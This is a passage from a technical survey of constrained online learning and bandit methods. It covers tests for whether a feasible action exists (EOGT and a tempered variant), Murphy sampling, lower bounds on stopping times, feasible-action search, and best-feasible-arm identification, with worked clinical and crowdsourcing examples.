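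Neither version requires slack, which earlier price methods relied on to bring prices back down. In each round, Yu and colleagues' learner instead subtracts an extra amount, based on its past prices, from its tally of violations. The true total violation equals the final tally plus everything subtracted, and both are small enough to keep the total at order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Regret is also of order √T. But this learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, including the values at actions it didn't play.

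*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) studies a setting closer to a bandit problem. The learner sees a noisy constraint value for the action it played and noisy estimates of how reward and constraint change near that action. Aggarwal assumes "common feasibility", meaning some fixed action is feasible in every round, possibly with no slack. Regret is then of order √T. The largest total excess over any block of consecutive rounds is of order √(T log T), so a battery of that size could cover all the overuse.

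Common feasibility does not guarantee that a learner can keep both regret and roundwise violation sublinear. Aggarwal compares two problems that satisfy common feasibility and have reward x. In the first, the limit is always x ≤ 1/2 and the readings contain noise of +0.3 or −0.3. In the second, the readings are exact but the limit switches at random between 0.2 and 0.8. The learner sees the same data in both. If it always plays 0.4, its regret is 0.1 per round in the first problem. In the second, it exceeds the limit by 0.2 in half of the rounds, so its average violation is also 0.1. A higher action increases the violation in the second problem, and a lower one increases the regret in the first. Over T rounds, either the regret in the first problem or the total violation in the second must therefore be at least 0.1T.

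The √T bounds on S_T for DOSS and R-COLTS avoid this difficulty by assuming that the constraints are fixed and that all variation in the readings is noise. If the limit on a patient's dose varies from day to day, soft enforcement in each round may be impossible. Aggarwal proves that even when the noise is normal with known variance, regret and roundwise violation can't both grow like a power of T with exponent below 1.

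Another response is to accept a lower benchmark. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, study the same kind of multi-step problem as Zuo and Stradi. If the constraints come from a fixed distribution, regret and roundwise violation are both of order √T without any slack. If an adversary chooses them, the learner competes with only a fraction

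ρ/(1 + ρ)

of the best reward available without constraints, where ρ is the slack that the safest policy keeps in every episode, even at its worst step. The fraction comes from mixing. If no excess is larger than 1, a policy that gives this weight to the best policy and the rest to the safest one is feasible in every episode.

With ρ = 0.25 the benchmark is 20% of the best reward, and with ρ = 0.01 it is about 1%. At ρ = 0 the benchmark is zero, so the regret bound guarantees nothing useful. The bound on total violation still holds, but ρ is by definition between 0 and 1, so some policy must at least meet the constraints in every episode. If the program were infeasible and never changed, violation would have to grow in proportion to T here too.

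*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* keeps the full benchmark, which must meet the constraints only in total and may break them in many rounds. Its bounds worsen as the constraints change more. In return for the full benchmark, the paper assumes that some strategy has slack in every round, which keeps the learner's estimated set of safe strategies from becoming empty. A learner that gets feedback only on the option it played needs a single option with slack in every round.

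The paper measures change by C, the total distance between each round's mean constraint values and a fixed set of values. If one option's mean constraint value moves by 0.1 in 500 of 10,000 rounds, C is at most 50. Violation, counting only the excess in each round, is of order √T + C. Regret is also of order √T + C if the learner sees every option's constraint values and losses, but √T + C√T if it sees only those of the option it played (bandit feedback). Ignoring constants, the regret bound in this example is 150 in the first case and 5,100 in the second, so with bandit feedback even a small change in the constraints can make the bound nearly useless.

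## Testing whether a feasible action exists

In their paper on testing feasibility, Gangrade and colleagues check the feasibility assumption before optimising. A tester plays actions and uses only the constraint readings, since rewards don't affect feasibility. When the data are clear enough, it stops and answers "feasible" or "infeasible". A test is reliable if its answer is wrong with probability at most δ, whatever A is. The aim is a reliable test that stops early.

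The sign of the signal level Γ determines whether a feasible action exists. Γ is the slack that results when two players play a game optimally. The first picks an action x to maximize the slack, and the second sees x and picks the constraint with the least slack at x. The second player is needed because constraints can conflict. For example, a program that requires both x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ −0.5 is infeasible, although each constraint is easy to satisfy alone.

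### The idea with one constraint

With a single constraint, Γ is the largest slack of any action in X. For the buyer who needs 80% accuracy from workers who label 90% and 50% of images correctly, Γ is 0.1. If the buyer split the tasks evenly and averaged the readings, the average would approach 70%, and the buyer would wrongly conclude that no split is feasible. The buyer needs the average reading at the best split but doesn't know which split that is.

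An ordinary bandit algorithm provides this. The tester treats slack as the reward and runs any method with low regret. Let W_t be the sum of the slack readings over the first t rounds. Then

W_t = tΓ − (regret so far) + (sum of the noise).

The regret of a good linear bandit method grows like d√t, and the noise adds up to about √t. The term tΓ grows linearly in t, so it eventually dominates both. The average W_t/t therefore approaches Γ, and W_t reliably has the same sign as Γ once t is well above d²/Γ².

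This sketch omits a rule for choosing which reading to add to the sum when there are several constraints. It also omits a bound on regret and noise that holds in all rounds at once, which the tester needs because it checks after every round whether to stop.

### The algorithm

Gangrade and colleagues call their test EOGT (ellipsoidal optimistic-greedy test). Round t goes as follows:

1. Compute the estimate Â_t and the noise scale ρ_t from the readings so far.
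2. Play the x_t in X that maximises min_i (α − Â_t x)_i + ½ρ_t(x), which is the highest plausible value of an action's worst slack.
3. Let i_t be the constraint with the least estimated slack at x_t. Add that constraint's slack reading to W.
4. Stop if |W_t| > β_t. Answer "feasible" if W_t is positive and "infeasible" if it is negative.

The tester chooses its action optimistically, as other bandit methods do, because it learns only about the actions it plays. It chooses the constraint greedily, using the estimates with no allowance for error. This is safe because the tester gets a reading for every constraint in each round, whichever one it chooses.

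The stopping boundary, for t ≥ 3, is

β_t = Σ_{s≤t} ρ_s(x_s) + √(4t·log(22·log t / δ)).

The first part covers errors in estimating the constraints, and the second covers the noise in the readings. A sum of t noise terms is typically of size √t, but a tester that checks after every round has many chances to see an unusually large sum, and would eventually see it exceed any fixed multiple of √t. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, an extra factor of about √(log log t) is enough to prevent this. Gangrade and colleagues use a version by Howard and colleagues (2021) that holds in every round simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ/2. With δ = 0.05, the extra factor raises the multiple of √t by less than 7% between round 1,000 and round 1 billion.

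### Why the sign is right

As long as the confidence sets contain A, the true slack of constraint i_t at x_t is within ρ_t(x_t) of Γ. Gangrade and colleagues prove a lower bound for feasible programs and an upper bound for infeasible ones, but both bounds hold in either case.

The slack can't be much lower than Γ because the tester chooses actions optimistically. At the safest action in X, every constraint has a true slack of at least Γ, so its estimated slack plus ½ρ_t is also at least Γ. The tester chose x_t over that action, so the estimated slack of i_t plus ½ρ_t(x_t) must be at least Γ too. The true slack of i_t is at most ½ρ_t(x_t) below its estimate, so it is at least Γ − ρ_t(x_t).

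The true slack of constraint i_t at x_t is at most Γ + ρ_t(x_t). No action has a worst slack above Γ, so some constraint j has a true slack of at most Γ at x_t, and an estimated slack of at most Γ + ½ρ_t(x_t). The tester chose i_t because its estimated slack was the lowest, so that estimate is also at most Γ + ½ρ_t(x_t). The true slack of i_t exceeds its estimate by at most another ½ρ_t(x_t), which gives the bound.

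Adding up the rounds and including the noise gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|W_t − tΓ| ≤ β_t in every round t.

The confidence sets account for half of the error probability and the noise for the other half. If |W_t| exceeds β_t, W_t has the same sign as Γ, so the tester's answer is right. The tester also stops by the time t|Γ| exceeds 2β_t.

The inequality also implies that Γ lies within β_t/t of W_t/t throughout the run. A tester who runs out of money before reaching an answer can still report this interval.

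If Γ is exactly zero, W_t stays within the boundary forever with probability at least 1 − δ, so the test will probably never stop. Γ is zero, for example, when two drugs must be given in an exact ratio. That program is feasible, and methods such as R-COLTS can work with it, but no finite amount of noisy data is enough to distinguish it from a program that is infeasible by a tiny amount. After about d²/ε² rounds, the test can show only that Γ is within about ε of zero.

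### How long the test takes

By the elliptical potential lemma, the noise scales sum to at most about d√t plus √(dt·log(m/δ)), up to logarithmic factors. The test stops when t|Γ| overtakes twice the boundary, so the expected number of rounds is of order

d²/Γ² + d·log(m/δ)/Γ².

Suppose a clinic has five compounds, ten side effects, a signal level Γ of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Ignoring constants and the other logarithmic factors, the two terms are 2,500 and about 2,650. With 1,000 side effects instead of ten, the second term would rise only to about 4,950, because it grows slowly with the number of constraints. Halving Γ would multiply both terms by four.

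The constants are large, however. With Gangrade and colleagues' published constants and noise of standard deviation 1, the proof guarantees only that the test for the original clinic stops within about 20 million rounds with probability 95%. An actual run can stop much sooner, because β_t depends on the noise scales of the actions played. If the tester settles early on a good action, these noise scales shrink quickly and the boundary rises more slowly than in the worst case.

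Some dependence on 1/Γ² is unavoidable. Even a tester who knew the safest action and its tightest constraint would need about log(1/δ)/Γ² readings to distinguish a mean slack of Γ from one of −Γ.

#### Rare but very long runs

A few runs can be extremely long even when the average is not. If early readings happen to make the safest action look bad, the tester may avoid it and then never get the readings that would correct the mistake. EOGT guards against this by computing the noise scale in round t at an error probability of δ/(2t^N), where N > 1. This makes the confidence sets stricter over time, so the tester eventually tries the neglected action again.

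The wait can still be long. For any probability η below δ, Gangrade and colleagues prove that the chance of a run longer than

(2 + 1/|Γ|)·(δ/η)^(1/N) + (the main bound, with Γ/2 for Γ and η for δ)

is at most η, apart from rounding. The first term grows like a power of 1/η, which is what statisticians call a heavy tail. They think this is probably unavoidable for EOGT, since with one constraint it uses the optimistic method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, whose regret has a heavy tail too.

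The size of the problem depends on N. In the clinic example with η equal to one in a million, the first term is about 2,700 rounds for N = 2, compared with 20 million rounds in the main bound. The first term rises to about 600,000 rounds as N approaches 1. Choosing a larger N adds little to the main bound, which depends on N only through a logarithm.

A second version, tempered EOGT, removes the heavy tail by exploring more in late rounds. It uses a bonus introduced by Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2023). Writing q_t(x) for xᵀV_t⁻¹x, the tester plays the action that maximises

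min_i (α − Â_t x)_i + √(t/d)·q_t(x) + √(d·q_t(x)).

The first bonus term grows with t at any action the tester has rarely sampled, so the tester can't leave a direction unexplored for long. The expected number of rounds is of order d³/Γ² + d·log(m/δ)/Γ². The probability of a much longer run now falls exponentially with its length, since reducing that probability to η adds only about d·log(1/η)/Γ² rounds.

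The extra factor of d may come from the proof rather than the method. To show that W_t doesn't fall too low on a feasible program, the proof has to bound the uncertainty at the safest action, which the tester may not have played, and the inequality it uses is loose. On infeasible programs, only the uncertainty at x_t matters, and the corresponding bound is tighter.

A more serious drawback of tempered EOGT is that its boundaries are fixed in advance and contain large constants. In the clinic example, the published boundary would keep the test running for about 700 billion rounds, even if every slack reading were exactly 0.1. Gangrade and colleagues recommend the tempered version when rare but extreme delays would be very harmful, but with these constants it is a theoretical result about tails and can't be used in practice as it stands.

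### Why more dimensions need more rounds

Earlier theory suggested that confirming feasibility shouldn't depend on the number of actions at all. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, studied the case of K separate options and one limit. The question is whether the option with the lowest mean is below the limit. For normal readings with standard deviation 1, they showed that any test with error probability δ needs roughly

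- 2·log(1/δ)/Γ² readings if some option is feasible, and
- 2·log(1/δ)·Σ_a 1/g_a² if none is, where g_a is the amount by which option a exceeds the limit.

Proving feasibility takes only one feasible action, whereas proving infeasibility means ruling out every action. In the rheumatoid arthritis trial that Chen and colleagues used, for example, the safest dose has slack of 0.05 when the limit on the infection rate is 0.21, and 1/0.05² is 400. When the limit is 0.15, all five doses are infeasible, and the sum of 1/g_a² over them is about 11,300.

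#### Murphy sampling

A tester should spend nearly all its readings on the safest option if some option is feasible, and otherwise divide them in proportion to 1/g_a², so that options near the limit get the most. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that ordinary Thompson sampling allocates readings correctly only when a feasible option exists. Always playing the option with the smallest lower confidence bound works only when there is no feasible option.

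Murphy sampling, named after Murphy's law, is a way to choose which option to play when testing whether any option has a mean below the limit. The tester draws a mean for every option from its current beliefs, redraws until at least one mean is below the limit, and then plays the option with the lowest mean. If a feasible option exists, the redrawing soon stops mattering and the method becomes Thompson sampling. If none exists, the tester still keeps only draws that contain a feasible option, so it tends to play the option most likely to be feasible under its current beliefs. Each reading tends to make the option played look less likely to be feasible, so the tester moves on to others, and this divides the readings in the right proportions.

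In simulations, Murphy sampling beat the lower-bound rule on a feasible problem with ten options and matched it on an infeasible problem with five, where ordinary Thompson sampling did very badly. Kaufmann and colleagues also improved the stopping rule by pooling the readings of several options that all look feasible. Pooling can prove that at least one of them is feasible before there is enough data to prove it for any single option.

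Murphy sampling is hard to extend to linear constraints because the tester would have to draw matrices A for which some action is feasible, and the set of such matrices is md-dimensional and non-convex.

#### The cost of searching

If only one of 1,000 options is feasible, the tester has to find it, which should take more readings when there are more options. The bound for feasible problems doesn't include the number of options, K, because it describes the limit as δ goes to zero. The number of readings needed for the search depends little on δ, so in that limit it is negligible compared with the log(1/δ) term. But at δ = 0.05, 2·log(1/δ) is only about 6, and it doesn't reach 1,000 until δ is about 10⁻²¹⁷.

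Kaufmann and colleagues knew that the limit could be misleading and added a term for moderate δ. But for feasible problems, that term is at most about 1/(KΓ²), which shrinks as K grows, and it is positive only if δ is below 1/(2K³), which is 0.0005 for ten options. They left improving the dependence on K as an open question.

Gangrade and colleagues answer it for the worst case. They prove that for every reliable test there is a feasible problem with one constraint and signal level Γ on which the expected number of rounds is at least

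((1 − 2δ)³/79)·d/Γ².

The hard problems have d options. One has slack Γ, and all the others exceed the limit by a tiny amount ε. The proof has three steps:

1. Compare this problem with one in which every option exceeds the limit by ε. The right answers differ, but the data differ only at the good option. A reliable test must therefore usually play the good option about 1/Γ² times.
2. Compare two problems that have the good option in different places, k and k′. Imagine that after about 1/Γ² plays of either option, its further readings come from the good distribution in both problems. Until then, the tester has too little data to tell the problems apart. It can't reliably give option k many plays in one problem and few in the other, so it must often play a bad option about 1/Γ² times as well.
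3. Average over all d places where the good option could be. Every option needs about 1/Γ² plays on average, which adds up to d/Γ².

Step 2 is needed because step 1 alone gives only 1/Γ², with no factor of d. To extend the result to linear programs, Gangrade and colleagues let X be the set of probability vectors and treat each action as a random choice among the options.

The constant in this lower bound is small, as in most lower bounds in this field. For d = 10, Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is only about 9 rounds. It does show that the number of rounds needed must grow with d.

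This lower bound is smaller than EOGT's upper bound of d²/Γ². With K separate options, where K is less than d², an adapted version of EOGT would need only about K/Γ² rounds, which matches the lower bound. For general linear programs, problem-specific upper and lower bounds in linear bandit theory commonly differ by a factor of d.

### Simulations and early stopping

Gangrade and colleagues tested EOGT on the unit ball with two constraints. In one set of simulations, they varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 10 and fixed |Γ| at about 0.71. In the other, they used four dimensions and varied |Γ| from 0.2 to 1. They ran each setting 50 times on a feasible and an infeasible program, with δ = 0.1.

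The test gave no wrong answers in 1,800 runs, when the guarantee would have allowed about 180 errors, so the boundary is probably much wider than it needs to be. But the problems were easy, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1 and the stopping time should be proportional to the noise variance. The simulations also set N to 1, which the theorem on stopping times doesn't cover.

They also tried stopping early on feasible programs. After each round, the tester computes the average x̄ of the actions played so far. If x̄ has positive slack under every plausible matrix, a feasible action exists and the test can stop. Stopping this way was typically more than ten times as fast as waiting for W_t to cross the boundary, in every dimension and at every signal level they tried. The early stop adds no risk of error, because the proof for EOGT already relies on the confidence sets being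 correct.

Gangrade and colleagues leave open why early stopping helps so much. A partial explanation is that β_t sums the noise scales from every round, including the large early ones, while the check on x̄ uses only the current confidence set. If the tester plays one action throughout, the average noise scale is twice the current one, which is itself twice the error that the check on x̄ has to allow for. Together these make a factor of four, which corresponds to a factor of 16 in the number of rounds.

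The same reasoning applies to infeasible programs, but they didn't simulate early stopping for those. The tester could stop as soon as the maximum in step 2 is negative, which is when the optimistic set becomes empty. In the running example with actions from 0.6 to 1, where Γ = −0.05, this would take about 10,000 rounds with noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05. Reaching EOGT's boundary, with N = 2, would take about 700,000 rounds.

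If X is convex, early stopping also has a worst-case guarantee on feasible programs. Each action played has slack of at least Γ − ρ_t(x_t) on every constraint, so x̄ has slack of at least Γ minus the average noise scale. That average is of order d/√t, and the noise scale at x̄ is at most about as large, so x̄ must pass the check after about d²/Γ² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The running sum is therefore more useful for the theory than as a stopping rule.

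#### Computation

Step 2 of EOGT is NP-hard even with one constraint, for the same reason that choosing an action in DOSS is. For the simulations, Gangrade and colleagues used the same polytope approximation as for DOSS. In EOGT, this approximation requires (2d)^m optimisations per round, or 400 for two constraints in ten dimensions, and raises the expected number of rounds to about d³/Γ². Even these small simulations took about four hours on an ordinary computer.

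### Unsafe actions and safe starting points

The test isn't designed to avoid breaking constraints. In the running example, where the learner picks x between 0 and 1 subject to x/2 ≤ 1/4, its first action is x = 1, which breaks the constraint by the most. With no data, every action has the same estimated slack, so the test picks the one with the largest noise scale. A clinic therefore couldn't run EOGT on patients without accepting some harm, and it would be better to use it in laboratory tests or simulations.

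The total constraint violation is limited, though. On a feasible program, an action breaks a constraint only if its noise scale exceeds Γ, and then by at most ρ_t(x_t)²/Γ. The squared noise scales sum to about d², up to logarithmic factors, so the total violation is at most about d²/Γ. On an infeasible program, the total violation by the end of the test is also about d²/|Γ|, as with DOSS. When |Γ| is smaller, the test takes longer and the total violation is larger.

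When early stopping confirms feasibility, the tester has found an action, x̄, that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Hard-enforcement methods need a known safe action, and they can use x̄. But the guaranteed margin is barely above zero when the test stops, so it is worth collecting more readings to establish a larger one.

Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) make this search the goal in *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling*. Their algorithm, FAST, either reports that the program is infeasible or returns an action whose margin is at least (1 − ε)Γ, for a user-chosen ε. In each round, it adds coupled random noise to the estimate of A and plays the action with the best worst-case slack under the resulting matrix. If X is a polytope, FAST can find this action by solving a single linear program, which removes the computational obstacle in EOGT.

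FAST stops after about d³/(ε²Γ²) rounds, and its total violation by then is about d³/|Γ|. Other sampling methods also have the extra factor of d that FAST has compared with EOGT. A learner that uses FAST first and then a hard-enforcement method has regret of order d^(3/2)√T/Γ, and its total violation doesn't grow with T.

With d = 5, Γ = 0.25 and ε = 1/2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the search takes 8,000 rounds and causes a total violation of 500. R-COLTS, which skips the search and tolerates small violations throughout, has a violation bound of about 11,000 over a million rounds. Its regret bound is also about 11,000, compared with about 45,000 for the learner that searches first. Searching first therefore suits long runs in which violations are harmful. It is unsuitable when every round must satisfy the constraints, because the search itself violates some.

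### Harder questions about the same constraints

Most users want more than to know that a feasible action exists. They may want one feasible option, a list of all of them, or the best one. The drug trial, again with an infection limit of 0.21, shows how much these tasks can differ in difficulty. Each figure below is the sum of 1/gap² over the comparisons that the data must settle. Only the relative sizes matter, and the figures exclude the effort of searching.

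| Question | Comparisons that decide the cost | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is any dose feasible? | 0 mg against the limit | 400 |
| Which doses are feasible? | every dose against the limit | about 1,002,000 |
| Which feasible dose works best? | 75 mg against the limit, and against 150 mg on response | about 127,000 |

The second task needs so many samples because the infection rate at 150 mg is only 0.001 below the limit. Someone looking for the best dose can skip comparing that rate with the limit and instead show that 150 mg works slightly less well than 75 mg. The first task needs few samples because 0 mg is a placebo. If the clinic leaves the placebo out, the safest dose is 75 mg and the sample requirement rises to about 1,480.

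Finding one feasible option is called good-arm identification, since options in a bandit problem are usually called arms. *Reward Maximization for Pure Exploration* (2024) restates a lower bound by Kano and colleagues for yes-or-no readings. As δ goes to zero, finding the first good option takes as many readings as proving that one exists, and each further good option takes additional readings. *Multi-thresholding Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (2025) handles several limits at once and bounds the expected stopping time whether or not a good option exists. Finding all feasible options is called the thresholding bandit problem.

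#### The best feasible option

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find the best feasible option when rewards and constraints are linear. Its algorithm, BESIDE, works in rounds and halves its error tolerance each time. In each round, it first takes measurements to learn which options are safe, then takes more to compare the rewards of the options still in contention. It rejects a bad option by showing either that the option violates a constraint or that a safe option earns more, whichever is easier.

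A learner needs to plan its readings both to compare rewards and to check safety. Camilleri and colleagues give one problem where planning only to compare rewards takes about 1/ε³ readings, while BESIDE takes 1/ε². On another problem, planning only for safety takes 1/ε^(3/2) readings, while BESIDE takes 1/ε.

In the worst case, BESIDE needs about d²/ε² readings to find an option within ε of the best reward, and no method can do better, even without constraints. BESIDE can't replace a feasibility test, because it assumes that a feasible option exists and the option it returns may break each limit by up to ε.

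Testing first adds few readings when Γ is much larger than ε, since d²/Γ² is then far below d²/ε². With Γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the test takes about a hundredth of the readings. Γ is usually much larger than ε because it depends on the safest action, while the best action normally lies on the edge of what the constraints allow. In crowd work, for example, a few excellent workers are enough to prove that a quality target is achievable. The cheapest way to meet the target probably also uses workers who are close to it, and checking them takes much longer.

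The test loses this advantage when it also requires a high reward. In the running example, Γ is 1/4. Requiring a reward of at least 0.4 reduces Γ to 1/30, so the test takes about 56 times as many rounds. If the required reward is 0.5, the highest possible, Γ is zero and the test never reaches an answer. A learner therefore can't find the optimum quickly by testing one reward target after another.

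In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025), the learner tests one property at a time, as when a laboratory measures a drug's potency, solubility and toxicity in separate experiments. It may answer that no option is feasible. Rejecting an infeasible option takes only one failed constraint, so the number of tests needed depends on its largest violation, whereas accepting an option means checking all its constraints. The method's expected number of tests matches the paper's lower bound as δ goes to zero, but it treats options as unrelated, so it can't use one option's readings to judge another. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) keeps the linear structure and fixes the number of readings in advance, as a laboratory with a fixed budget would have to.
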